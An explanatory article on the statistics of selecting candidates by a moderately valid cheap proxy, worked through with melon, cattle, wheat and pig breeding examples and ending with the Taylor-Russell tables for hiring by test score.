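# Selecting on a cheap proxy that is only moderately valid for the true target

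## The response to selection on an imperfect measure

Selection on a proxy means choosing among candidates by a cheap measure because the quality that matters is expensive, slow or destructive to measure. A breeder cannot test the meat of a bull that must stay alive to sire calves. An employer learns how well an applicant works only after hiring them, and a drug company learns whether a molecule helps patients only after years of trials. Developers of language models face the same problem when they use an automatic score to choose among a model's answers or among several models. In all these cases the proxy correlates with the quality that matters, but often only moderately.

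When candidates are selected on an imperfect measure, the expected gain in the quality wanted equals the gain from equally severe selection on a perfect measure, multiplied by the correlation between the imperfect measure and that quality. Animal breeders were using this rule by the 1940s. The candidates may be animals, applicants, molecules, a model's answers or whole models. The derivation needs only averages and a linear relationship between the measure and the quality.

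### Terms and an example

A fruit buyer at a wholesale market wants sweet melons. Sugar content is the *true target*, the quality that the selector wants to improve but that is expensive or slow to measure. The buyer could measure it exactly by cutting each melon open, but would then have none left to sell. Instead, the buyer holds a small meter against the rind and chooses melons by the reading, which is the *proxy*, the cheaper measure used for selection.

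In an invented example, the melons average 12 per cent sugar, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 1 percentage point. Each reading equals the true sugar content plus an error unrelated to it. The errors raise the standard deviation of the readings to 2 percentage points.

The *validity* of the proxy, written r, is the correlation between the proxy and the true target across the available candidates. For the melons it is 0.5, the middle of the moderate range of about 0.3 to 0.7. Breeders call this correlation *accuracy*. Lush (1944) compared formulas for rating bulls and held that a formula's real accuracy is its correlation with the bull's true transmitting ability.

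*Reliability* is a different property. It is how closely repeated measurements of the proxy agree with one another, whether or not they predict the target. A good kitchen scale would give the same weight for a melon every time, but that weight might be almost useless for predicting the melon's sugar content.

*Selection intensity*, written i, is the average proxy score of the selected candidates minus the average of all candidates, measured in standard deviations of the proxy. Groen Kennisnet's *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, a page of Dutch teaching material on animal breeding, defines it this way. The *response* is the resulting gain in the true target, here the average sugar content of the chosen melons minus that of the whole lot.

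### Deriving the rule

Write T for the target, P for the proxy and σ for a standard deviation. If the relation between the two is a straight line, candidates with a given proxy score have, on average, this target value:

average T at score P = mean T + r × (σ_T / σ_P) × (P − mean P)

The factor in front of the last bracket is the regression slope of T on P, which is their covariance divided by the variance of P. For the melons it is 0.5 × 1/2, or 0.25, so a melon that reads one point higher on the meter has, on average, a quarter of a point more sugar.

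Now average both sides over the selected candidates alone. The left side becomes their mean target value. On the right only P varies from candidate to candidate, and since the line is straight, the average of the line's values is the line's value at the average. Moving mean T to the left gives:

response = r × (σ_T / σ_P) × (mean P of the selected − mean P of all)

By definition the last bracket equals i × σ_P. The spread of the proxy cancels, and what remains is the rule:

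response = i × r × σ_T

A perfect measure has r = 1 and gives a response of i × σ_T, so the response to an imperfect measure is the fraction r of that. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on breeding theory, derives the result the same way and states it as intensity times accuracy times usable variation. The chapter treats the most general case, in which breeders measure one trait in one animal to change another trait in a relative's offspring. In the algebra, only the meaning of T depends on inheritance.

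The prediction relies on two assumptions, the first being that the proxy and the target are related by a straight line. The chapter compares two groups of parents with the same average score, one in which every parent sits at the average and one that mixes low and high scorers. The two groups have the same expected offspring if the relationship is a straight line but not if it is curved, in which case the average score of the selected parents is no longer enough to predict the response. Someone picking from the top needs to know the upper end of the curve, but a correlation computed over the whole pool mostly reflects the crowded middle. If the highest meter readings come largely from unusually thin rinds, a line fitted to all the melons predicts more sugar at the top than the buyer will find. The curve can even turn downwards there, so that the target falls as the proxy rises. This is called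 overoptimisation, and researchers have studied it most closely in language models.

The second assumption is that r comes from the same kind of candidates as those now up for selection. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, explains that a breeder's prediction fails if the estimate behind it was poor, if the environment has changed since, or if earlier selection has altered the population. Suppose the melon grower has already sorted the crop, reducing the standard deviation of sugar from 1 to 0.5, while the meter's errors remain as large as before. The validity drops from 0.5 to 0.28. The spread of the target has also halved, and the two losses multiply, so at the same intensity the buyer gains little more than a quarter of what the unsorted crop would have given. Validity depends on the pool as well as the measure, so a figure from one pool can be badly wrong for another.

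A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, appears nowhere in the derivation. Anyone with the scores in hand can compute i directly from them. Normality comes in when a selector wants to know i in advance from the fraction of candidates to keep. (If proxy and target are jointly normal, the relation is also certain to be linear, which is one reason why textbooks like the assumption.)

### How much stronger selection can buy

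For a normally distributed proxy, i equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction kept. Keeping the top 5 per cent, for instance, puts the cut-off at 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.103, so i is 0.103 divided by 0.05, or 2.06. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) gives one line of code for the formula, and Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* tabulates values of i based on a standard textbook by Falconer and Mackay. Multiplying i by r gives the response in standard deviations of the target.

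| Fraction kept | i (response at r = 1) | Response at r = 0.7 | Response at r = 0.5 | Response at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Top 1% | 2.665 | 1.87 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.367 | 2.36 | 1.68 | 1.01 |

Keeping one candidate in a thousand on a proxy with r = 0.5 gains 1.68 standard deviations on the target. Keeping one in ten on a perfect measure gains more, 1.755, even though the selection is a hundred times less strict. Matching that gain with the proxy would require an intensity of 3.51, which in the same table means keeping about 0.06 per cent of candidates, or roughly one in 1,700.

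The selection intensity, i, grows slowly as selection becomes stricter. Going from selecting one in ten to one in a hundred adds 0.91 to i, and the next tenfold step adds only 0.70, though each step requires ten times as many candidates. The response is also proportional to the validity, r. At one in a hundred, raising r from 0.5 to 0.63 increases the response as much as making the pool ten times as large.

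Moderate validity therefore reduces the response by a constant proportion. With r = 0.5, the response is half of what perfect measurement would yield at the same intensity, whether the selector keeps one in ten or one in a million. Under the assumptions above, harder selection never reduces the response, and the response has no absolute ceiling, because for a normal distribution i rises without bound as selection becomes stricter and the response rises with it. If someone observes a plateau or a decline, one of the assumptions has failed.

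At the other extreme, a proxy with no validity gives no response, however intense the selection. Walsh similarly warns breeding students that "one can get lots of selection but no response" when parents barely pass a trait on to their offspring.

### Taking the best of n

Often the selector draws a fixed number of candidates, n, and keeps the best one. The intensity is then the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 10 this is 1.539, somewhat below the 1.755 for the top tenth of a large pool, because some batches of ten contain no very high scorer, while others contain two and one of them is discarded.

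No simple exact formula exists for the expected maximum. Su (2025) shows in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* that it grows like the square root of 2 ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. That expression shows how flat the curve is but gives poor estimates, such as 2.15 at n = 10, which is too high. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares methods and includes code, treats the expression as an upper bound and finds it very inaccurate for small samples. The page also fits a polynomial in ln n to exact values. This polynomial is far more accurate than the square-root expression and stays accurate up to about n = 800.

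According to that polynomial, a proxy of validity r = 0.5 needs about 575 candidates to match the best of ten under a perfect measure, because the expected maximum has to double from 1.539 to 3.078. The number needed rises steeply as r falls. At r = 0.7 about 44 candidates suffice, while at r = 0.3 the required maximum is 5.13, which takes around four million.

The square-root expression is inaccurate for small n, but it does explain this rapid growth. Setting r times the square root of 2 ln m equal to the square root of 2 ln n, and solving for m, gives m = n raised to the power 1/r². With a validity of 0.5, m is therefore roughly n to the fourth power. For n = 10 this gives 10,000, far above the true 575, but the exponent is right in the limit of very large pools. A selector may accept such numbers when candidates cost almost nothing, as when a computer generates them, but nobody can when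 each candidate is a calf or a job applicant.

All these figures are averages, and an individual winner can fall well short of them. If the two measures are jointly normal with r = 0.5, the target values of candidates with identical proxy scores still have a standard deviation 0.87 times that of the whole pool. The top scorer on the proxy is also unlikely to be the best candidate on the target. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* discusses this under the phrase "the tails come apart" and explains that, for any correlation short of 1, the chance that the same candidate tops both rankings shrinks as the pool grows. This is consistent with the rule, because the winner's expected target value still rises with n. A selector who wants a good melon, rather than the sweetest one in the market, should consider only that expected value.

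### The winner's score overstates the winner

Suppose the buyer keeps the tenth of the melons with the highest meter readings. Their readings average 1.755 proxy standard deviations, or 3.5 points, above the mean, so the average reading is 15.5 per cent sugar. The rule gives a response of 1.755 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.88 points. The melons' true sugar content therefore averages 12.9 per cent, and the real gain is about a quarter of the gain shown on the meter.

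The fraction that survives is r squared, and the reason takes two lines. When the proxy is the target plus independent noise, r equals σ_T / σ_P, so that σ_T = r × σ_P. Putting this into the response formula gives:

response = i × r × (r × σ_P) = r² × (i × σ_P)

The bracket at the end is the apparent gain. One factor of r is the loss from imperfect selection, and the other arises because noise increases the spread of the scores the buyer sees. The breeder's equation is the same formula with r² called heritability, where the proxy is the animal's own measured trait and the target is the part of that trait it passes on.

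An unbiased meter, whose errors average to zero over all the melons, still overstates the sweetness of those with the top readings. A melon gets a top reading partly by being sweet and partly by having a large positive error. The absolute overstatement grows as selection gets stricter, from 2.6 points for the top tenth of the melons to about 5 points for the top thousandth.

A selector who knows r can correct for it by pulling every score towards the mean, multiplying its distance from the mean by r² (or by the regression slope if the proxy and target are in different units). The correction doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, so the choice stays the same, but it does change how good the chosen candidate is expected to be. This matters when someone has to decide whether the winner is worth its price, or compare it with a candidate that did not go through selection.

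### Why repeating the measurement helps only so far

A buyer can reduce the meter's error by averaging several readings of each melon. How much this helps depends on where the errors come from. In the example, the readings have a variance of 4, of which sugar accounts for 1 and errors account for 3. Suppose 2 of those 3 come from things that change with each reading, such as the angle at which the buyer holds the meter, and the other 1 comes from the thickness of the rind, which is the same for every reading of the same melon.

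Two readings of the same melon then share the sugar and the rind, which make up half of the total variance, so the reliability is 0.5. Averaging four readings cuts the variance of the changeable part from 2 to 0.5 and raises the validity from 0.5 to 0.63. Averaging a thousand removes nearly all of that variance, but the validity rises only to 0.71. This is the correlation between sugar content and the noise-free proxy, the average reading the meter would give for a melon with that rind. More readings measure the sugar and the rind together more precisely but don't separate them.

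*Short-term Changes in the Mean* derives the general formula in the setting of animals that breeders measure repeatedly:

validity of the mean of n measurements = r × √( n / (1 + (n − 1) × reliability) )

As n grows, the validity of the average of n measurements approaches a maximum of r divided by the square root of the reliability. A selector can therefore tell beforehand whether more measurement is worthwhile. If r and the reliability are both 0.5, repetition can raise validity to 0.71. If r is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.95, the maximum is 0.51, so repetition adds almost nothing. High reliability, usually considered a merit, here means that the measure's errors mostly recur each time, so averaging does not remove them.

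Retesting the winners with the same proxy removes the part of the overstatement that is due to unreliability but leaves the part that is due to the proxy measuring something else. When the buyer takes fresh readings of the top tenth of melons, the average falls from 15.5 to 13.8 per cent, because the lucky angles do not repeat. This is still above the true figure of 12.9 per cent, because the thin rinds that helped those melons reach the top tenth also raise the second reading.

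Getting past the ceiling requires different information, such as readings from a second instrument that the rind does not affect. Breeders combine such measures in a *selection index*, a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to maximise its correlation with the true target. Hazel (1943) showed that the gain from selecting on an index equals the usual product, with the correlation between index and target in place of r.

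Repeating measurements also reduces the number of candidates that can be measured when the total number of measurements is fixed. In the chapter's example, a breeder can make 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once each means keeping a tenth of them, at a selection intensity of 1.75, while measuring 100 animals five times each means keeping half, at an intensity of 0.79. With a reliability of 0.2, the value in another of the chapter's examples, the five measurements raise validity by two thirds, but the response still drops by a quarter. Even if single measurements were almost pure noise, measuring 100 animals five times would barely match the response from measuring 500 once.

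The melon buyer is in the opposite position, with far more fruit than shelf space. If the buyer can take 4,000 readings and keep ten melons, one reading on each of 4,000 melons gains about 1.55 points of sugar, while four readings on each of 1,000 melons gain about 1.69. When selection is this severe, cutting the pool to a quarter of its size reduces selection intensity only slightly, and the better measurement more than makes up for the loss.

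## Farm animals and crops bred on indicator traits

A breeder who wants heavier cattle is trying to raise the weight of the next generation. That weight depends on the genes the parents pass on, so even an exact measurement of a parent's own weight is only a proxy. Breeders can measure the trait they want to improve, or another trait that is cheaper to measure, available earlier or less affected by chance. They call the substitute an *indicator trait*, and choosing parents by it *indirect selection*.

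### Heritability and genetic correlation

The true target in breeding is the *breeding value*, the part of an animal's merit in a trait that it passes on to its offspring. A measurement of the animal reflects both this value and other influences, such as feed, weather, disease and gene combinations that break up when it breeds.

*Heritability* (h²) is the share of the variance in a measured trait that comes from differences in breeding value. Breeders estimate it from the resemblance between relatives. In *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females*, Silva de Carvalho, Lázaro and colleagues (2025) used Brazilian farm records to estimate a heritability of 0.40 for weight at 450 days of age in Nellore cattle, a beef breed. The square root, h, is the correlation between an animal's own measurement and its breeding value, which is 0.63 here. Selecting directly on weight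 therefore means selecting on a moderately valid proxy for breeding value, even if the scale is perfectly accurate.

The *genetic correlation*, written r_A, is the correlation between the breeding values for two traits. It arises when the same genes affect both traits, or when the genes for them lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. It can differ widely from the correlation a farmer sees in the herd. The School of Environment and Rural Science's *Genetic Correlation Genotype by Environment Interaction*, a university lecture, gives the example of muscle depth and fertility, which may have no genetic correlation but still be correlated in the herd because the same surroundings favour both. Selecting on muscle depth would then not improve the next generation's fertility.

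The two correlations can even have opposite signs. The correlation in the herd combines a genetic and an environmental part, where r_E is the correlation between the environmental influences on the two traits:

correlation in the herd = h_x × h_y × r_A + √(1 − h_x²) × √(1 − h_y²) × r_E

In the Nellore data, weight at 450 days has a genetic correlation of −0.28 with *stayability* at 48 months, which records whether a cow has weaned at least three calves by that age. The remaining influences on the two traits correlate at +0.17. With heritabilities of 0.40 and 0.11, the formula gives a correlation of about +0.07 between the traits as observed in the herd. Given the genetic correlation, selecting for higher weight should lower stayability, although a breeder who looked only at the observed traits would expect it to help slightly.

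### Comparing indirect with direct selection

Call the indicator x and the target trait y. The response formula requires the correlation between the measured indicator and the breeding value for the target. If the environmental influences on x have nothing to do with the genes for y, the two vary together only through the breeding value for x. Their covariance is then r_A × σ_Ax × σ_Ay, where σ_A stands for the standard deviation of breeding values. Dividing by the standard deviations of the measured indicator and of the target breeding value leaves r_A × σ_Ax / σ_Px, and since σ_Ax / σ_Px is h_x:

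validity of the indicator = h_x × r_A

Direct selection has validity h_y. Both routes aim at the same breeding value, so σ_Ay cancels when one response is divided by the other:

indirect response / direct response = (i_x × h_x × r_A) / (i_y × h_y)

With equal selection intensities, selecting on the indicator improves the target more than direct selection only if h_x × r_A is larger than h_y. Since r_A cannot exceed 1, the indicator has to be more heritable than the target, and the genetic correlation has to be strong enough to preserve that advantage. The lecture uses the example of selecting salmon on length to increase their weight. If length has a heritability of 0.16, weight has a heritability of 0.09 and the genetic correlation is 0.95, the ratio of h_x × r_A to h_y is 1.27. If the heritability of weight is 0.39, the ratio drops to 0.61. With the original heritabilities but a genetic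 correlation of only 0.15, it is 0.20.

A cheap indicator can also outperform direct measurement because it lets breeders measure more candidates. Suppose they need ten parents and can measure the target on 100 animals or the indicator on 1,000. They would keep the top tenth using the target or the top hundredth using the indicator, with selection intensities of 1.755 and 2.665. The indicator then gives the larger response if its validity is at least 66 per cent of the direct measure's. The advantage is greater when half the candidates cannot be measured directly. For instance, breeders cannot measure litter size in boars, but they can measure testis size. *Influencing prolificacy of sows by selection for physiological factors*, by Johnson, Zimmerman and colleagues, describes testis size as highly heritable and genetically correlated with the number of eggs that females release.

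Breeders usually care about the gain per year, which is the gain per generation divided by the *generation interval*, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. An indicator that can be measured early may shorten this interval. If it halves the interval, it needs only half the validity to produce the same gain per year.

### Predicted gains in Nellore cattle

Silva de Carvalho and colleagues applied these formulas to several possible indicators of weight at 450 days. They assumed a selection intensity of 1, which means keeping roughly the best 38 per cent of animals. Each predicted gain is the validity multiplied by 15.6 kg, the standard deviation of the breeding values.

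| Trait selected on | Heritability | Genetic correlation with weight at 450 days | Validity | Predicted gain in weight at 450 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 450 days | 0.40 | 1 | 0.63 | 9.84 kg |
| Weight at 365 days | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 9.27 kg |
| Loin eye area | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.07 kg |
| Rump fat thickness | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.26 kg |
| Stayability at 48 months | 0.11 | −0.28 | −0.09 | −1.44 kg |

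Selecting on weight at 365 days achieves 94 per cent of the direct gain, which is unsurprising because the animal already has most of its later weight at that age. The measurement is also available 85 days sooner. If the breeder can mate the animals a full 85 days earlier, indirect selection gives more gain per year when the generation interval under direct selection is less than about four years. On a farm with a fixed mating season, the earlier measurement may bring no benefit.

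Loin eye area, the cross-section of the main back muscle, has low heritability and a low genetic correlation with weight. The estimate of that correlation is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.41, so the response could be anything from a loss of 0.3 kg to a gain of 2.4 kg. Rump fat is the most heritable trait in the table but almost useless here because its genetic correlation with weight is so low. Silva de Carvalho and colleagues report the response to selection on stayability as 1.44 kg without a sign, but the negative genetic correlation makes it a loss.

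### Crops in which the indicator should win

Plant breeders sometimes predict a larger gain from indirect selection than from direct selection. Biradar, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen use efficiency in bread wheat*, grew 50 wheat lines in southern India for two seasons, at the recommended dose of nitrogen fertiliser and at half that dose. They wanted to know whether selection in well-fertilised fields would also improve wheat for farmers who can't afford much fertiliser. Breeders treat one trait measured in two environments as two correlated traits, so the same ratio applies.

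For the chlorophyll content of leaves shortly before the ears emerge, the ratio was 1.18. Selection under full fertiliser should therefore raise chlorophyll under half fertiliser by 18 per cent more than selection under half fertiliser would, because heritability was 0.68 with full fertiliser and only 0.43 with half. The exact figure is doubtful. The estimated genetic correlation was 1.05, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the formula with the published heritabilities gives 1.31, or 1.25 if the correlation is capped at 1. Selection under full fertiliser is still better with any of these ratios. For grain yield, however, the ratio was 0.82, so a breeder who wants higher yields on poor soil would do better to select on yields from poor soil.

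The genetic correlation between the two fertiliser levels also varied greatly by trait. The lecture's rule of thumb is that differences between environments matter little in practice unless this correlation is below 0.80. Biradar and colleagues estimated 0.93 for grain yield but 0.08 for plant height, so height under full fertiliser is almost useless for predicting height under half fertiliser.

Lozada, Godoy and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic Prediction and Indirect Selection for Grain Yield in US Pacific Northwest*, used the light reflected by wheat plots in Washington State as a proxy for yield. Reflectance at particular wavelengths indicates how green and dense the crop is. An index of this reflectance, taken early in grain filling, had a heritability of 0.63, against 0.19 for yield. Selecting on the index was predicted to improve yield 1.17 times as much as selecting on yield itself,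 which implies a genetic correlation of about 0.64. Selecting on a moderately correlated indicator can thus work better than selecting on the target directly if the target is noisy enough.

Lozada and colleagues also checked what share of the top quarter of lines by yield the reflectance measures would have picked. For the group of indices that included the best one, the share ranged from 24 to 66 per cent depending on the environment, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. But yield in a single season is a poor standard for this check. Among the lines with the highest yields in 2017, the correlation with yield in 2018 was 0.08 at one site and 0.14 at the other, so some of the lines that the sensor missed had probably yielded well that year by chance.

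The biggest predicted advantage comes from saving time. Crain, Haghighattalab and colleagues (2021), in *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, worked on intermediate wheatgrass, a perennial grass that the Land Institute in Kansas is turning into a grain crop. Their proxy is a *genomic prediction*, which a statistical model trained on plants with known DNA and field results calculates from a plant's DNA. Breeders can apply it to seedlings and complete a selection cycle in one year instead of two.

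To improve spike yield, the weight of grain per seed head, breeders could test 10,000 plants in the field or analyse the DNA of 4,000, and would choose 100 parents either way. The selection intensity is lower with DNA analysis (2.338, against 2.665 for field testing), but its greater validity more than compensates, so the calculated gain per cycle is 1.29 times that from field testing. Because the cycle is also half as long, the gain per year is 2.6 times as large.

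Crain and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because the data come from one cycle at one location. Some of the estimates are impossibly high. The estimate for seed mass is 6.6 times the yearly gain, but with the heritability of 0.19 that they use, even a perfect prediction would give only 4.0 times the gain. This is probably because they correlated the genomic predictions with field values that another model had already smoothed using the same DNA markers, while the formula requires raw measurements. The estimate for spike yield is possible, but it assumes a validity of 0.88.

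### Combining several indicators

Breeders rarely have to rely on a single measure. Their selection index, also called the *Smith-Hazel index*, takes its weights from P, the matrix of variances and covariances of the measures, and g, the list of covariances between each measure and the target:

weights = P⁻¹ × g

If the measures were uncorrelated, each weight would be a covariance divided by a variance, the regression slope from the derivation of the rule. Multiplying by the inverse of P corrects for correlations between measures, so that information they share isn't counted twice. To select for several targets, breeders replace g with G × a, where G holds the covariance of each measure with each target's breeding value, and a holds the economic value of one unit of each target.

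An *indirect index* leaves out measurements of the target trait. The formula stays the same, but P lacks the target's row and column, and g lacks its entry. If breeders knew all the covariances exactly, adding the target's own measurement could not make the index worse, because the formula could give it a weight of zero. Breeders leave it out when it costs too much or comes too late.

The gain from combining proxies depends on how much they overlap. When two proxies have the same validity r and correlate with each other at c, the best index weights them equally and has this validity:

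validity of the index = r × √( 2 / (1 + c) )

Two proxies with r = 0.5 have a combined validity of 0.65 if they correlate with each other at 0.2, but only 0.53 if they correlate at 0.8. The formula is the one for repeated measurements with n = 2, with the correlation between the proxies, c, in place of reliability. A second proxy that correlates highly with the first is therefore little better than a second reading of the first. Adding a third proxy of the same kind raises the validity to 0.73 when all of them correlate at 0.2 and to 0.54 when they correlate at 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, adding more such proxies cannot raise the validity above 0.56.

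The best weight can be negative even for a proxy that correlates positively with the target. Suppose one proxy has a validity of 0.5, another has 0.2, and they correlate at 0.8. On a standardised scale the best weights are 0.94 and −0.56, and the index reaches 0.60. The weaker proxy mostly measures the error in the stronger one, so subtracting it removes some of that error. (A gauge of rind thickness would do this for the melon buyer.)

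Such an index depends heavily on accurate covariances. If the two proxies correlate at 0.5 instead of the assumed 0.8, the same weights give a validity of 0.44, which is lower than that of the stronger proxy alone.

### More eggs, but not as many more piglets

Litter size in pigs seems well suited to indirect selection because breeders can record it only in females and only after a pregnancy. The number of eggs a sow releases, her *ovulation rate*, limits how many piglets she can have and has a heritability of about 0.40. Johnson and colleagues argued that selecting on such physiological traits beats direct selection if the traits are moderately heritable and have a moderate to high genetic correlation with the target. They added that breeders had very few estimates of the figures needed to check this.

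Researchers at the University of Nebraska selected one line of pigs for high ovulation rate, a proxy for litter size, and kept a control line with parents chosen at random. After nine generations, gilts (young females that have not yet had a litter) in the selected line released about 3.5 more eggs than those in the control line. The difference remained through many later generations without further selection, so the change in the proxy was inherited. If seven in ten of the extra eggs had become piglets, litters would have grown by about 2.5 piglets. Litter size showed a promising trend early on, but the trend did not persist into later generations.

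The usual explanation is that a smaller share of embryos survives when there are more of them. Litter size is the number of eggs multiplied by the share that survive to birth, so lower survival can cancel out a gain in eggs. In terms of the response rule, the relation between eggs and piglets flattens at high egg numbers.

Direct selection for litter size was not an easy alternative. *Selection for prolificacy in the pig* (Ollivier and Bolet, 1981) describes an experiment that began in 1965 with about 100 Large White females and selected on the number of piglets in a sow's first two litters. In theory, this should have added 0.25 piglets a year. Litter size rose at first, but again the trend did not last. Researchers in Nebraska then selected directly for litter size in pigs descended from the line with the high ovulation rate. *Correlated responses to selection for reproductive traits in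 swine* (Gama) reports that eight generations of this selection added 0.83 fully formed piglets per litter, with a standard error of 0.35.

The Nebraska group also tried an indirect index to deal with the loss of embryos. It gave positive weight to both ovulation rate and the share of embryos alive on day 50 of pregnancy, which the researchers determined by surgery. A pig's pregnancy lasts about 114 days, so the index covered less than half of it. After 11 generations, the selected line differed from a randomly bred control line as follows:

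| Stage | Advantage of the selected line per litter |
|---|---|
| Eggs released | 7.4 |
| Fetuses on day 50 | 3.8 |
| Fully formed piglets at birth | 2.3 |
| Piglets born alive | 1.1 |

Only about 15 per cent of the gain in eggs carried through to live piglets. More than half of the gain in fetuses at day 50, the last point the index covered, was also lost before birth or to stillbirth. Ovulation rate and the number of fetuses both had positive genetic correlations with the number of stillborn piglets, so selecting for them also selected for stillbirth.

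For the next three generations the researchers selected on the number of fully formed piglets instead. The selected line's advantage rose to 3.0 fully formed piglets and 1.4 live ones, but the number of piglets it weaned fell. For a farmer who sells weaned pigs, this is overoptimisation, because the proxies improved while the target got worse. Inbreeding also rose faster in the selected line and may explain part of the decline.

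A later experiment selected pigs in two stages, on ovulation rate (the proxy) and on the number of piglets per litter (the target). After seven or eight generations, one line had estimated breeding values 2.3 eggs and 2.8 piglets above those of its control line. These are statistical estimates rather than counts, so they aren't strictly comparable with the figures in the table. Still, the gain in piglets relative to eggs was far better than under the index, as one would expect when selection requires large litters as well as many eggs.

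### Why predictions wear out

The response formula covers one generation of selection, but breeders select again among the offspring of the selected parents. Developers do something similar when they repeatedly retrain a language model on its own best-scoring answers. By the second round, the variances and correlations in the formula have changed.

Selection reduces variance immediately because the selected parents are more alike than the population as a whole. If breeders keep the top tenth of animals, the variance of breeding values among the parents falls by a fraction equal to 0.83 times the squared validity. (The factor is i times the difference between i and the cut-off, or 1.755 × 0.473.) With direct selection on a trait of heritability 0.40, such as weight in the Nellore cattle, the reduction is 33 per cent. The next generation recovers half of this loss because the random shuffling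 of genes within families produces as much variation as before. If many genes of small effect govern the trait, the second round of selection gives 14 per cent less response than the first, and the response eventually levels off about 18 per cent below that of the first round.

An indicator that is better because it is more heritable loses more of its response in this way, since more accurate selection leaves the parents more alike. In the salmon example with a ratio of 1.27, selecting the top tenth in every generation lowers the ratio to about 1.22. Whenever indirect selection is better in the first generation, its advantage shrinks as selection continues, and direct selection sometimes overtakes it. A breeder planning a long programme should therefore require a higher genetic correlation than the one-generation formula suggests.

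Selection also makes useful genes more common, and a gene that every animal carries no longer contributes any variation. This can change a genetic correlation much faster than it changes the variances. Genes that move two traits in the same direction add to their covariance, while genes that move them in opposite directions subtract from it. Suppose the first group contributes 6 and the second −4, and each trait has a genetic variance of 10, so the genetic correlation is 0.2. Breeders who select for both traits mainly favour the genes that improve both. If the contribution of these genes shrinks from 6 to 4 as they approach fixation, each variance falls by a fifth and the correlation falls to zero.

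Mortimer and James (1987), in *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection*, studied how changes in genetic parameters affect an index meant to improve one trait while holding a second constant. The index's weight on the second trait is minus the genetic covariance between the traits divided by the second trait's genetic variance, so it stays correct only if the covariance and variance change in proportion. In their simulations over ten generations, the index generally kept working only when a single gene affected the second trait. Their model used four genes with large effects, and they expected the index to keep working for longer with many genes of small effect.

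They also describe an experiment by Eisen (1977), who selected mice for weight gain over ten generations while trying to keep feed intake unchanged. The results matched the prediction for four generations. After that, feed intake began to move in the same direction as weight gain.

The Nellore herds also gained less than predicted. Direct selection at an intensity of 1 should add 9.84 kg to weight at 450 days per generation, but the estimated breeding values rose by 1.77 kg. The breeders were not selecting on that weight alone at that intensity, so the difference doesn't refute the formula. Stayability at 48 months declined slightly over the same generations, as expected from its negative genetic correlation with weight.

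The standard remedy is to re-estimate the variances and correlations from the current population and recalculate the weights. Mortimer and James suggest doing so every generation for a restricted index. Crain and colleagues plan a similar step for wheatgrass. Each year they would plant 1,000 to 1,200 of the new seedlings in the field and use the results to update the genomic prediction, so that it lags only one cycle behind the plants under selection.

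Breeders can also use the errors of earlier predictions to improve later ones. Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad, in *A method to predict the response to directional selection*, point out that the breeder's equation often errs in the same direction from one generation to the next, for example because the analysis omits a trait that is also under selection. Their method estimates this bias from past responses and adds it to the next prediction. It uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a model's forecast with noisy measurements according to how reliable each has been. In a selection experiment on fruit-fly wings and in simulations of tooth development, the method predicted the response better than the breeder's equation alone. The correction starts at zero and builds up from observed responses, so it can't improve the prediction for the first generation.

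## Hiring by test score

Hiring is a simpler case than breeding because the people selected do the job themselves, so inheritance plays no part. The proxy is a test or interview score, and the true target is how well the applicant would do the job. In the 1930s, hiring tests usually had validities between 0.20 and 0.50, and many psychologists considered such tests almost worthless.

### Why a validity of 0.50 looked like 13 per cent

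Their pessimism came from an index of forecasting efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − √(1 − r²)

If a test's validity is r, the spread of performance among people with the same score is √(1 − r²) times the spread among all applicants. At r = 0.50 this factor is 0.87, so knowing the score reduces the typical error in predicting one person's performance by only 13 per cent. At r = 0.20 the reduction is 2 per cent. Even a validity of 0.87 only halves the error, which a perfect test would eliminate.

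In 1939 Taylor and Russell, two psychologists at the Western Electric Company, argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* that employers should judge a test by the share of the people hired who turn out to be satisfactory. An employer filling a hundred posts doesn't need an accurate forecast for each person, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel out across the group.

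### The Taylor-Russell model

The model has three inputs: the validity of the test, the share of applicants hired, and the *base rate*, which is the share of all applicants who would turn out satisfactory. It assumes that test scores and performance are jointly normal. Applicants above a cut-off on the test are hired, and those above a cut-off on performance count as satisfactory. The model calculates the share of hires who are satisfactory by dividing the number of people above both cut-offs by the number above the test cut-off.

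Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them would be satisfactory, and the employer hires the 100 with the highest scores. A test with no validity yields 50 satisfactory workers, the same as choosing at random. A test with r = 0.25 yields 67, and one with r = 0.50 yields 84. The benefit shrinks quickly as the employer becomes less selective:

| Share of applicants hired | Satisfactory at r = 0.25 | Satisfactory at r = 0.50 | Satisfactory at r = 1 |
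|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 84% | 100% |
| 30% | 62% | 74% | 100% |
| 50% | 58% | 67% | 100% |
| 70% | 55% | 60% | 71% |
| 90% | 52% | 54% | 56% |

An employer who must hire nine out of ten applicants gains little even from a perfect test. Greater selectivity can make up for low validity. If an employer hires the top fifth of applicants on a test with r = 0.50, 78 per cent of the workers hired are satisfactory, slightly more than if it hired the top 65 per cent on a perfect test.

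The base rate matters as well. With one applicant in ten hired, Taylor and Russell's tables give these results:

| Base rate | Satisfactory at r = 0.25 | Satisfactory at r = 0.50 | Satisfactory at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| 20% | 34% | 52% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

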